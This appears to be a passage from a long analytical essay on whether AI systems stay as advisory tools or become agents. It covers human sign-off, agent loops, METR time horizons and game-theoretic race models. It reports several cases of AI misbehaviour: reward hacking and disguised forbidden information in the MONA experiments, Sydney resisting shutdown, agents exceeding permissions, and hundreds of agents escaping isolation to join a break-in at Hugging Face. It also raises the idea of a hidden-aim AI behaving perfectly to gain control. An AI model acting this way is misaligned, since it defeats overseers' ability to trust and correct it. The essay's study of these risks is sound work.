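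Medical trials fit this account fairly well. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, and half could also consult GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the researchers wrote its prompts carefully, and the cases were already summarised, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to find out what is relevant.

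How people receive the advice also matters. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI system each assess a case, then had the system write a comparison of the two opinions. Clinicians who worked this way averaged 82% to 85%, while those using conventional resources averaged 75%. A comparison draws attention to disagreements, where overruling an opinion could help.

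The best evidence from practice comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, whose detection results Hernström and colleagues published in 2025, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores, where a second reading was most likely to matter. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group but found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the trial had no group in which the AI system decided alone, so it doesn't show what the remaining human readings added.

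Forecasting gives similar results. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities or events. Those who could consult a leading model of the time were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical forecasts. Participants also did better with an assistant that the researchers had told to be overconfident. The trial mainly compared groups of people, so it is evidence that a model's advice improves human forecasts, but it doesn't show whether a person using a model forecasts better than the model alone.

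None of these studies measures how well a person prevents rare disasters. Suppose a reviewer's unnecessary changes cost an average of £10 per plan. If one plan in 10,000 would do £1 million of damage, and the reviewer stops half of those, the review prevents an average of £50 of damage per plan, so it is worthwhile even though it makes the typical plan worse. An experiment with a few hundred decisions would show the £10 loss but probably include no disasters. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for deciding whether sign-off is worthwhile, although automation bias makes it doubtful that a reviewer would stop half of the disasters.

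### Advanced chess

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue the year before, played a match of *advanced chess*, in which both players could consult a computer. The players chose the moves and used the computers mainly to avoid tactical mistakes. In a 2005 freestyle tournament, which allowed any mixture of people and machines, two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs' skill was in directing the programs and choosing between their suggestions.

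That advantage didn't last. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, from about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution shrank to preparing opening moves before the game. As the programs improved, suggestions worth overruling became too rare for people to recognise.

Chess is a severe test, because the rules fix what counts as winning and the program knows them as well as any player. In most practical decisions, the user knows something the system doesn't, such as whether a family would accept a longer commute in return for a garden. A better planner still needs that information, but the user can often supply it at the start, which weakens the case for a human decision on each later step.

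### What a system learns by acting

So far we have assumed that the system is equally capable whether or not a person makes the decisions. Gwern Branwen's second and more unusual argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is that acting also makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose what to look at, what to study and which experiment to run learns faster than one given a fixed set of data.

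Suppose a material breaks above a certain temperature, which could be any of 1,024 settings on an oven. A system that chooses its own tests starts in the middle. If the sample survives, the system tries the middle of the upper half. It keeps halving the range and finds the exact setting after ten tests. A system that has to learn from tests at random temperatures may need on the order of a thousand to be as precise, because most of them are too far from the breaking point to add information.

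The difference is larger when success takes a long series of steps. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm that has to grip an object. A large set of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that only studied this data could never learn what success looks like. An agent can repeat its most promising attempt, vary it and improve. Records of experts contain few examples of what follows the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them, so a system trained on these records may behave foolishly as soon as conditions become unusual. In that case the lack of agency makes the system less safe as well as less capable.

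Gwern adds what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose only to communicate, so its best strategy scores at least as well as the tool's. He acknowledges the main assumption, which is that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead for its early experiments to pay off.

That assumption can fail because the proof compares the best strategies that exist, while developers have to use the one that training finds. A larger range of options takes longer to explore, and an agent that experiments on patients or power stations while it learns may do a lot of damage before it learns not to interfere. The proof also doesn't show that agents are safe. By the same reasoning, an agent's worst available strategy is at least as bad as a tool's. And a higher score doesn't mean a better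 result if the score omits something people care about, such as how far passengers have to walk to a bus stop.

Much of the argument also depends on a narrow definition of a tool. Gwern has in mind a system trained only on fixed data, with no choices to make while it learns or computes. Karnofsky's tool had only to leave the final action to a person. Most of the choices that Gwern lists never affect anything outside the computer:

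| What the system chooses | Example | Effect on the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| How to compute an answer | Which part of a picture to examine, and how long to keep working | None |
| How to train | Which examples to study next | None |
| How to design a network | How many layers to use | None |
| Which data to request | A search query, or a question to an expert | Usually small |
| Which experiments to run | A movement of a robot arm, or a medical trial | Direct |

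A tool in Karnofsky's sense can have everything in the first three rows, and a person can approve many of the requests in the fourth. One of Gwern's own examples supports this reply. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no person had ever reached. All of those games took place inside a computer, and the finished program could still have shown its chosen move to a person. Similarly, a system can practise programming on an isolated machine and then only propose changes to real software.

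Bostrom's oscillator example shows that choices inside the computer aren't automatically harmless. So giving a tool these abilities preserves much of its performance but brings back some of the risk that restricting it to reporting was meant to avoid.

A tool AI can't run many experiments quickly in the real world. If a technician performs the ten oven tests at one a day, the results take ten days, which is tolerable. But if a robot needs 100,000 attempts to learn a grip, a person approving one attempt a minute would need about 1,700 hours. A good simulation would solve this problem for the robot. Nobody can reliably simulate how a new drug affects the human body or how voters will respond to a new tax, but people will run those experiments slowly whether a person or an AI designs them.

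### Rewarding only the steps an overseer endorses

Developers can also limit what an agent learns from the results of its actions. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with later rewards as well as its own, using the sum *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The system can therefore learn to take a step that looks pointless or harmful if it leads to a high reward later.

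MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer thinks it will be later. The overseer, a person or another AI model, judges this before seeing how things turn out. The system can still follow a long plan, but only through steps that the overseer considers sensible in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while the quality of its programs suffered. With MONA, the model earned approval for its tests only if they were good tests, so it gained nothing by making the next step easier. In another experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass on, in disguised form, information about applicants that it was supposed to leave out, and MONA prevented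 this too.

In the third experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole in a small simulated grid. It was supposed to deliver one box, and a camera would then end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box and deliver more. With MONA, it delivered one box and stopped.

In each case the MONA system earned less of the reward that ordinary training pursued, but it did more of what the designers wanted. The method would lose useful performance where a good plan surprises the overseer. AlphaGo made moves that strong players at first took for mistakes, and an overseer with their judgement would have trained it not to make them. A MONA system's long-term planning is limited by what its overseer can recognise as promising, so the reporting bottleneck reappears in training. The language-model tasks had only two steps, too few to measure how much performance the method would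 lose on a project that lasts for months.

MONA avoids the delay in the earlier example of 100 decisions. The overseer's judgements shape the system during training, and developers could then let it act without waiting for human approval. It is therefore a way to build a safer agent, but it gives the user no chance to refuse a particular plan.

### Work where sign-off costs little

In some fields people mostly want information, so a system that only provides information delivers most of the value. Protein structure prediction is a clear example. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released more than 200 million structures predicted by its AlphaFold system, with a confidence score for each part of a structure. Biologists look up the predictions they need and decide what to do with them, and they would gain little if AlphaFold could also order chemicals.

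AlphaFold is also a partial counterexample to Gwern's claim about learning, because it became extremely good without performing any experiments. Its developers did use one technique from his list. They had an early version predict the shapes of several hundred thousand other proteins, kept the predictions it was most confident about, and trained the final version on these as well. This improved the system without giving it the ability to act on the world.

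In other cases, a step other than approval takes the most time. Suppose a system designs a new enzyme in an hour, a chemist takes a day to approve the design, and a laboratory takes six weeks to make and test it. Removing the chemist would shorten each round by just over 2%. Large organisations often have delays of their own. According to Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects*, agents can finish rewriting old software in months, but the speed of the project still depends on change management, the work of getting an organisation to adopt the new version.

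Waiting for approval makes little difference only while the other steps are slow. If an automated laboratory could make and test the enzyme in six hours, a round would take 31 hours with the chemist's approval and seven without it. The chemist would be doing the same work as before, but removing the one-day wait would make the research more than four times faster.

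## How a reporting system becomes an acting one

A company that wants to skip the chemist's approval can keep the same AI system. Its programmers can send the enzyme designs straight to the laboratory's machines instead of to the chemist's screen, and the system does the same calculation either way.

### The master program

Tallinn made this point in May 2011, two days before Karnofsky first compared his system to Google Maps. At the time, Karnofsky had in mind a two-line program that predicts the result of an action and prints the prediction. In their published emails, Tallinn answered that such a system would be inherently unstable because somebody could connect it, on purpose or through a bug, to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a master program that repeatedly queries the system for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen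 in the atmosphere.

Applied to Karnofsky's later outline, the master looks roughly like this:

```
goal = "less oxygen in the atmosphere"
repeat:
    best_action = google_maps_agi(goal, data)
    execute(best_action)
    data = data + observe_results()
```

Here `google_maps_agi` stands for the search in Karnofsky's program, without the last line. The master calls `execute` where Karnofsky called `report`, then immediately gets another action from `google_maps_agi`. It also adds each action's results to the data, which Karnofsky kept fixed, so the next action can depend on them. The person who writes the master doesn't need to know how the system makes its predictions. If the system only prints answers, the master can read the printout, so building the system without code for acting doesn't stop anyone from adding that code outside it.

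Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody hooks the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". When Tallinn later asked whether adding a main loop would be trivial, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He was unsure about the `execute` step, because a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a working body. He still thought such a program would probably find ways to overpower people.

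He also said that if he owned such a system and were greedy, he might let it rewrite its own prediction function repeatedly until it found a fast and reliable way to take over the world. It would then show him the plan. The last thing he would want is to let it act for itself, because that would endanger him too.

### Tallinn's conditions

In June, Tallinn listed four things that Karnofsky would have to show before the Google Maps AGI could count as an argument against the Singularity Institute's work:

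1. The first AGI will almost certainly be of this kind.
2. People are very unlikely to use it, by accident or on purpose, to create another AGI.
3. Its prediction function has no side effects, such as taking over more computers to finish a hard calculation.
4. No significant part of the institute's research applies to it.

Karnofsky believed the first and agreed with the last. He saw no side effects in a function that only calculates. He thought he and Tallinn simply had different intuitions about whether people would use one AGI to create another. He expected developers to ask the system for improvements and consider its suggestions, but not to give it an open-ended task and full permission to act.

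Tallinn put the chance that the first three conditions would all hold at less than 10% just because there were several, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. Three independent conditions with an 80% chance each would all hold 51% of the time, and being 99% sure of all three requires being about 99.7% sure of each. But these conditions aren't independent, since developers who prefer tools are also less likely to turn one into an agent. Karnofsky had used the same kind of argument against the institute in May, saying its scenario required both a sudden leap in ability and a computer that rewrites its own code.

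### What software usually does

Karnofsky believed that software normally runs as a tool, and wrote that people connect a program to something that acts only once they are very confident this is safe. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives examples of machines that act without human approval. Computers allocate memory and cars adjust fuel mixtures this way, and factory robots move on their own instead of suggesting movements to workers through bracelets with blinking lights.

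These examples don't settle the matter, because Karnofsky was thinking of programs that people consult, while Yudkowsky was thinking of all the code that runs. Engineers also understood memory allocation and fuel mixtures very well before they automated them, which fits Karnofsky's claim that confidence comes first. The more important disagreement was over how much confidence people would wait for before automating a task.

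A tool can also come to control events without any new code if its users nearly always follow its suggestions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Each driver is free to ignore its directions, but so many follow them that the app changes the traffic and can make an area's roads worse for everyone, including people who live along a new short cut.

### GPT-4 in a loop

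Language models started out as Karnofsky expected. They predicted text, and the first version of ChatGPT could only answer. In *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Kahn (2023) describes how some users made ChatGPT the "co-founder" of a business. It came up with ideas and drafted plans, and the users did the rest.

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, wondered whether he could automate the whole process, so he wrote BabyAGI, a program that used GPT-4 to work through a list of tasks. The original version didn't execute its responses, but within weeks other developers had made versions that acted on the internet instead of only reporting. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, had released a similar program called Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4 came out.

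LangChain, which makes software for linking prompts together, was among those that built acting versions. Its *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* explains that, to run one of these agents, the developers wrote prompt templates and a `while` loop and connected both to their existing software for memory and tools.

Tallinn was right that the loop would be easy to write. Nakajima considered himself mainly an investor, not a programmer. The loop was evidently tempting too, since developers wanted to run his code, which surprised him. These developers may not have been as reckless as they look, because GPT-4 was too weak to do much damage on its own. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI. People need little reassurance to let a system act if they think it is weak.

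### Learning to recover from mistakes

The early loops worked badly. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) reports that GPT-4 could usually write a sensible to-do list but had trouble following it. One reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing its first task instead of starting the second. By the end of 2023, most people had given up on these programs.

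The newsletter attributes the failure to training by imitation. Around 2009, graduate student Stephane Ross trained a neural network to play a racing game by imitating his driving. He drove well and rarely left the middle of the road, so the network saw few examples of how to return to it. Once the network drifted, it was in an unfamiliar position, so it made a worse mistake and soon drove off the track. GPT-4 had learned mostly by imitating text, and its small mistakes early in a task probably led to larger ones in the same way.

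Errors add up over a long task even if they don't make each other worse. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99.9%, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time.

Ross solved his problem by letting the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed if he were driving. The network learned to recover, and after a few laps it stayed on the track. Nobody can correct every mistake a language model might make, so developers turned to reinforcement learning on tasks that software can score automatically, such as mathematics and programming problems. During 2024, they devoted a growing share of their training budgets to this kind of training.

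Early in 2024, the company StackBlitz tried to build a product that would write a whole application from a single request, but the models' code wasn't accurate enough. When its developers tested the models released in the middle of that year, the same idea worked. Other companies released agents that could write software, operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, or spend several minutes researching a report.

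The loop took a few weeks to write, but the training that made it useful took more than a year. Tallinn's word "trivial" applies only to the loop, though he had assumed an oracle that could already give a good answer every time the master asked.

### How long agents can work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that METR expects the model to complete half the time. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14 and a half hours in February 2026, but its horizon at 80% reliability was only about one hour.

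*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update estimates that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is 600 times the task length for GPT-4. This length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

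A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports running time on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use. The model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

METR's older tasks were mostly software problems with clear criteria for success, but ordinary jobs are messier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

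OpenAI also tested whether a model would exceed its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI normally adds, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The company designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers had evidently let agents act before they were as confident as Karnofsky expected them to be.

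### Scoring the forecasts

In April 2023, West asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* who had been right. One respondent, JP Addison, thought "both were fairly wrong". A single model could do far more kinds of work than supporters of tool AI had predicted, but the models were also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised Addison, who had expected such capable systems to need agency. Habryka objected that the models imitate people, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down.

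In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo thought that AI development was heading for agents by default and proposed a test of this view. Kokotajlo would admit to having been very wrong if, by 2028, the leading systems still couldn't take long series of actions on their own or learn while in use, and nobody had coordinated to prevent it. Today's agents already take long series of actions, so the prediction has passed the test.

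A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern's forecast was "winning out in the end" because companies were hurrying to turn the models into agents. The commenter's summary has held up better than Addison's description. General-purpose language models did start as tools, so Addison's description was fair at the time, but it was out of date within about two years.

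Karnofsky's assumption that a program could interpret a request about as well as a person has also held up fairly well. Another commenter recalled a 2017 talk about how hard it would be to get a machine to fill a cauldron without going to disastrous extremes. The commenter expected a robot running a model like GPT-4 to fill it without flooding the room.

Tallinn's worry that people would use one system to build another has come true for ordinary models. Understanding AI cites a report that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, kept it private, and used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Opus only produced text, but that text changed Sonnet without a person approving each judgement.

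Karnofsky changed his mind long before the first loops. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that experts had good reasons for ignoring the dangers of AI, such as the difference between tools and agents. In his longer personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he noted that he hadn't seen any AI researcher use the tool-agent distinction to argue against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which might make an effective agent "much easier and faster" to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought they were more likely to prove infeasible than he had before.

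By 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he suggested that an AI system with hidden aims might do best by behaving perfectly, because people would then put it "in charge of more and more stuff". In 2011 he had relied on people to wait until they were confident, but in this scenario they wait and their confidence is still misplaced.

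### When the limit lies in the model

The same copy of GPT-6 Astra can explain a tax form to one user and fill it in for another, depending on the scaffold, the permissions and whether a person approves each step. A calculator inside a trading program is only a calculator, though the whole program is an agent. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests that seem to come from an automated loop, though it may not recognise them all. If it lets people download the model, they can build whatever they like around it. RobertM, a participant in West's discussion, thought that the distinction between tools and agents hardly mattered for safety, because a system that plans better than people is dangerous whether or not its developers let it act, and people on the internet would soon connect it to the world if the developers didn't.

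Being a tool would be a property of the model itself if its training left it poor at long sequences of actions. GPT-4 was like this in 2023, though nobody intended it as a safety measure, and users couldn't fix this by writing a better loop. This is a stronger barrier than a missing `execute`, because overcoming it takes a lot of training rather than an afternoon of programming. However, anyone with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and enough computing power can train it further.

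The barrier would also make the model a worse tool. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. According to Understanding AI, imitation alone could not have produced it, because each extra word is another chance to go wrong. A model that goes wrong after 20 actions will probably also go wrong after 20 steps of a calculation, so people couldn't trust it to report a long plan either. Bengio's Scientist AI tries to build in the property during training by another route, with a predictor that can reason at length but has no preference about what happens. But anyone who puts that predictor in a loop with a goal and an `execute` line has built an agent.

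## Whether the restriction survives competition between developers

Competition gives developers a reason to add that line. In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn described a world with several competing Google Maps AGIs in May 2011. Each group would be under pressure to cut the time its system waited for a person, to improve its predictions, and to sabotage the other systems.

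Karnofsky agreed, "especially" about sabotage, but said the point "doesn't seem very relevant to me". He thought that whoever switched on such a system even a day before anyone else would probably win and could stop the other projects, which would remove the pressure to hurry. In June he wrote that he would feel fairly confident of at least a week's head start. A week would leave time for human sign-off, since a person working eight hours a day could review 336 decisions at ten minutes each.

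Karnofsky's answer covers only what happens after someone switches on a system. If everyone expects the first system to win, each group has more reason to hurry beforehand and may skip the repeated inspection and correction that he recommended. His answer also depends on one group being clearly ahead. In 2026 several companies sell models of similar ability, which is closer to the world Tallinn described.

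### A game with two developers

A small game with made-up numbers shows when competition would lead a developer to drop human sign-off. Two developers each choose whether to keep it.

- Each gets 50 points if both keep sign-off or both drop it, before counting accidents.
- If only one drops it, that developer gains *g* points and the other loses *g*, because customers move to the faster product.
- Each developer without sign-off costs both of them a further *d* points in expected accidents.

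The table gives one developer's score when *d* is 20.

| | The rival keeps sign-off | The rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 40, keep | 50 | −10 |
| *g* = 40, drop | 70 | 10 |
| *g* = 10, keep | 50 | 20 |
| *g* = 10, drop | 40 | 10 |

Dropping sign-off changes a developer's score by *g* − *d* whatever the rival does, so a developer gains by dropping it if and only if *g* is greater than *d*. When *g* is 40, both developers drop it and end up with 10 points each, instead of the 50 each would have had if both had kept it. When *g* is 10, both keep it without any agreement. Each developer is always 2*d* points better off if both keep it than if both drop it.

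A developer that drops sign-off does 2*d* points of damage but bears only half of it. If a court made that developer pay for the rival's half too, it would gain from dropping sign-off only if *g* were greater than 2*d*, so with *g* at 40 and *d* at 20 it would gain nothing. The game also leaves out losses to anyone else an accident might harm, which developers have even less reason to count unless the law makes them.

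The size of *d* depends on how well sign-off works. Suppose careful reviewers would prevent accidents worth 20 points, but tired ones who approve nearly everything prevent only 2. Then *d* is 2, and a developer gains by dropping sign-off even when *g* is 10. People who approve commands all day have a poor record as reviewers, which both reduces the protection sign-off provides and gives developers less reason to keep it.

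Developers might also play the game many times. Suppose each keeps sign-off until the other drops it, then drops it for good. With *g* at 40, a developer who drops it first gains 20 points once, then loses 40 in every later round. If each round matters *w* times as much as the one before, those losses add up to 40*w*/(1 − *w*), which is more than 20 when *w* is above one third. So sign-off can last among rivals who expect to meet again. It won't last if they can't see whether their rivals still require it, or if the winner of one round can end the game, as Karnofsky expected.

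### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams choose how much safety to give up, rather than only whether to keep or drop their precautions. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. With probability *s* the AI works, which is worth 1 to its builders and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Human sign-off would be one of the precautions a team could cut.

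Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams, *n*, rises.

The next table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 2 and *e* is 1. With these values, high capability can matter up to twice as much as cutting every precaution, and a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

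| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here because teams can see when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to discourage the runner-up, so it sets its safety level at the capability gap between them divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

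Reducing enmity (*e*) to 0.5 cuts the risk with five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that cut corners.

The race model warns against revealing capabilities, while developers in the repeated game need to see each other's precautions. An auditor could satisfy both by confirming that a laboratory still has people approving its agents' actions, without publishing how good the agents are.

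Restraint can also depend on what each side expects the other to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race between two companies that are either always safe or always unsafe, where an unsafe company may lose everything. If that risk is below about 51.5%, both play unsafe, and above about 92.1% both play safe. In between, each company does best by matching the other. At a risk of 70%, for example, a company whose rival is safe gets 59 points if it is also safe and about 36 if it is unsafe. If its rival is unsafe, it gets about 20 points by being unsafe too and 5 by being safe. In a race like this, a credible promise to be safe could be enough for both companies to choose safety.

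### How much delay a laboratory will accept

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much more slowly laboratories would conduct research under a common rule. In Gan's model, each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn, which reduces the danger at each later stage. The model concerns research speed in general, but waiting for human approval is one way to slow it.

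With *N* laboratories, each will accept one more month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the risk of catastrophe added up over time) by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories and Gan's other values, the threshold is about 8.3 percentage points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, each laboratory's counting only a third of the danger it creates adds 0.5, and the contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5. Under a rule that bound all three, the threshold for accepting the month's delay would be 0.25 points, because no laboratory could use the delay to overtake another.

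In this model, racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. The model assumes the 75% and the 18 months, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that laboratories are racing, but it does show how strong the contest must be if they race that fast.

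A head start matters much less in the fitted contest than in the one Karnofsky had in mind. A month's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's by 2.5. If early arrival mattered twice as much, the laboratories would put every spare processor into research. If a lead of a single day were decisive, persuading anyone to wait would be even harder.

Two of the results bear on human sign-off. When one laboratory holds back alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit is lost. When Gan required every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the laboratories raised their research share from 50% to 75%. The extra safety work still reduced the chance of catastrophe, but only from 75% to 53.6%. Developers might likewise use better tools for checking reports to approve more actions per hour instead of examining each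 one more carefully.

### Trading, weapons and research

In share trading, *g* is very large wherever the fastest trader gets the deal. A program that reacts to a price in 100 microseconds can react 10,000 times in the one second a person spends on the first order. One of Karnofsky's critics argued in 2012 that a program that only advised people on trades would lose to the automated traders already in the market. Another participant asked why human traders then still existed, and the reply was that they and their software still dominated much slower decisions, where a few seconds make no difference.

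Much of a fast trader's profit comes from slower traders, so the industry as a whole gains less from speed than each firm does. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, for example ten times a second. An order that arrived a microsecond early would then gain almost nothing. An exchange that adopted this rule would reduce *g* for every firm without asking any of them to hold back. But exchanges also compete with each other, and some earn money by selling faster connections, which gives them a reason not to adopt the rule.

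Accidents have not brought human approval back to fast trading. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. American regulators require automatic limits on what trading programs can order, but they don't require a person to approve each trade.

In war, a person may have no time to decide, or no way to communicate the decision. A missile flying at 800 metres a second covers its last four kilometres in five seconds, so warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. In Ukraine, jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and some drones can follow a chosen target without the link. The operator still picks the target, but can't change the decision once the link is cut. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person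 to approve every target.

A dispute in February 2026 showed that a developer can lose a customer that won't accept its restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. OpenAI said that its terms also kept people responsible for the use of force, so the dispute isn't a clear case of a rival gaining business by dropping a requirement for human approval.

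The laboratories are also handing their own research to agents. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures this work in more detail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the hardest software tasks, which involved the code that serves models to users. OpenAI said people were still central to the work.

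According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. If so, a laboratory without that assistance would progress only about 1.2 times as fast as before, and would need 20 months to do what Anthropic does in 12. But the estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models.

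Eight months is a large lead, but it overstates what a laboratory would lose by keeping human sign-off, because some of the assistance comes from tools that suggest code or explain results. A researcher can use those tools and still approve every action. Neither company has published how much its progress changes when people must approve each step, and that figure is needed to estimate *g*.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because that material could have helped other developers speed up. This is another sign that the company takes the race seriously. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such secrecy could make the race safer. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate.

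### Making accidents count

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made the risks of dropping the restriction more visible. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. Nobody had approved each of those steps, and doing so for 1,200 agents would have been difficult.

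OpenAI gave up some development time. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also reports that the company delayed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

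In response, OpenAI changed how it works, but it didn't return to having humans approve every action. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures may prevent more accidents than a tired reviewer would. They also reduce what human sign-off adds, and therefore the *d* that a developer risks by dropping it. These benefits depend on the new measures working better than the old ones, which were supposed to isolate the Hugging Face agents.

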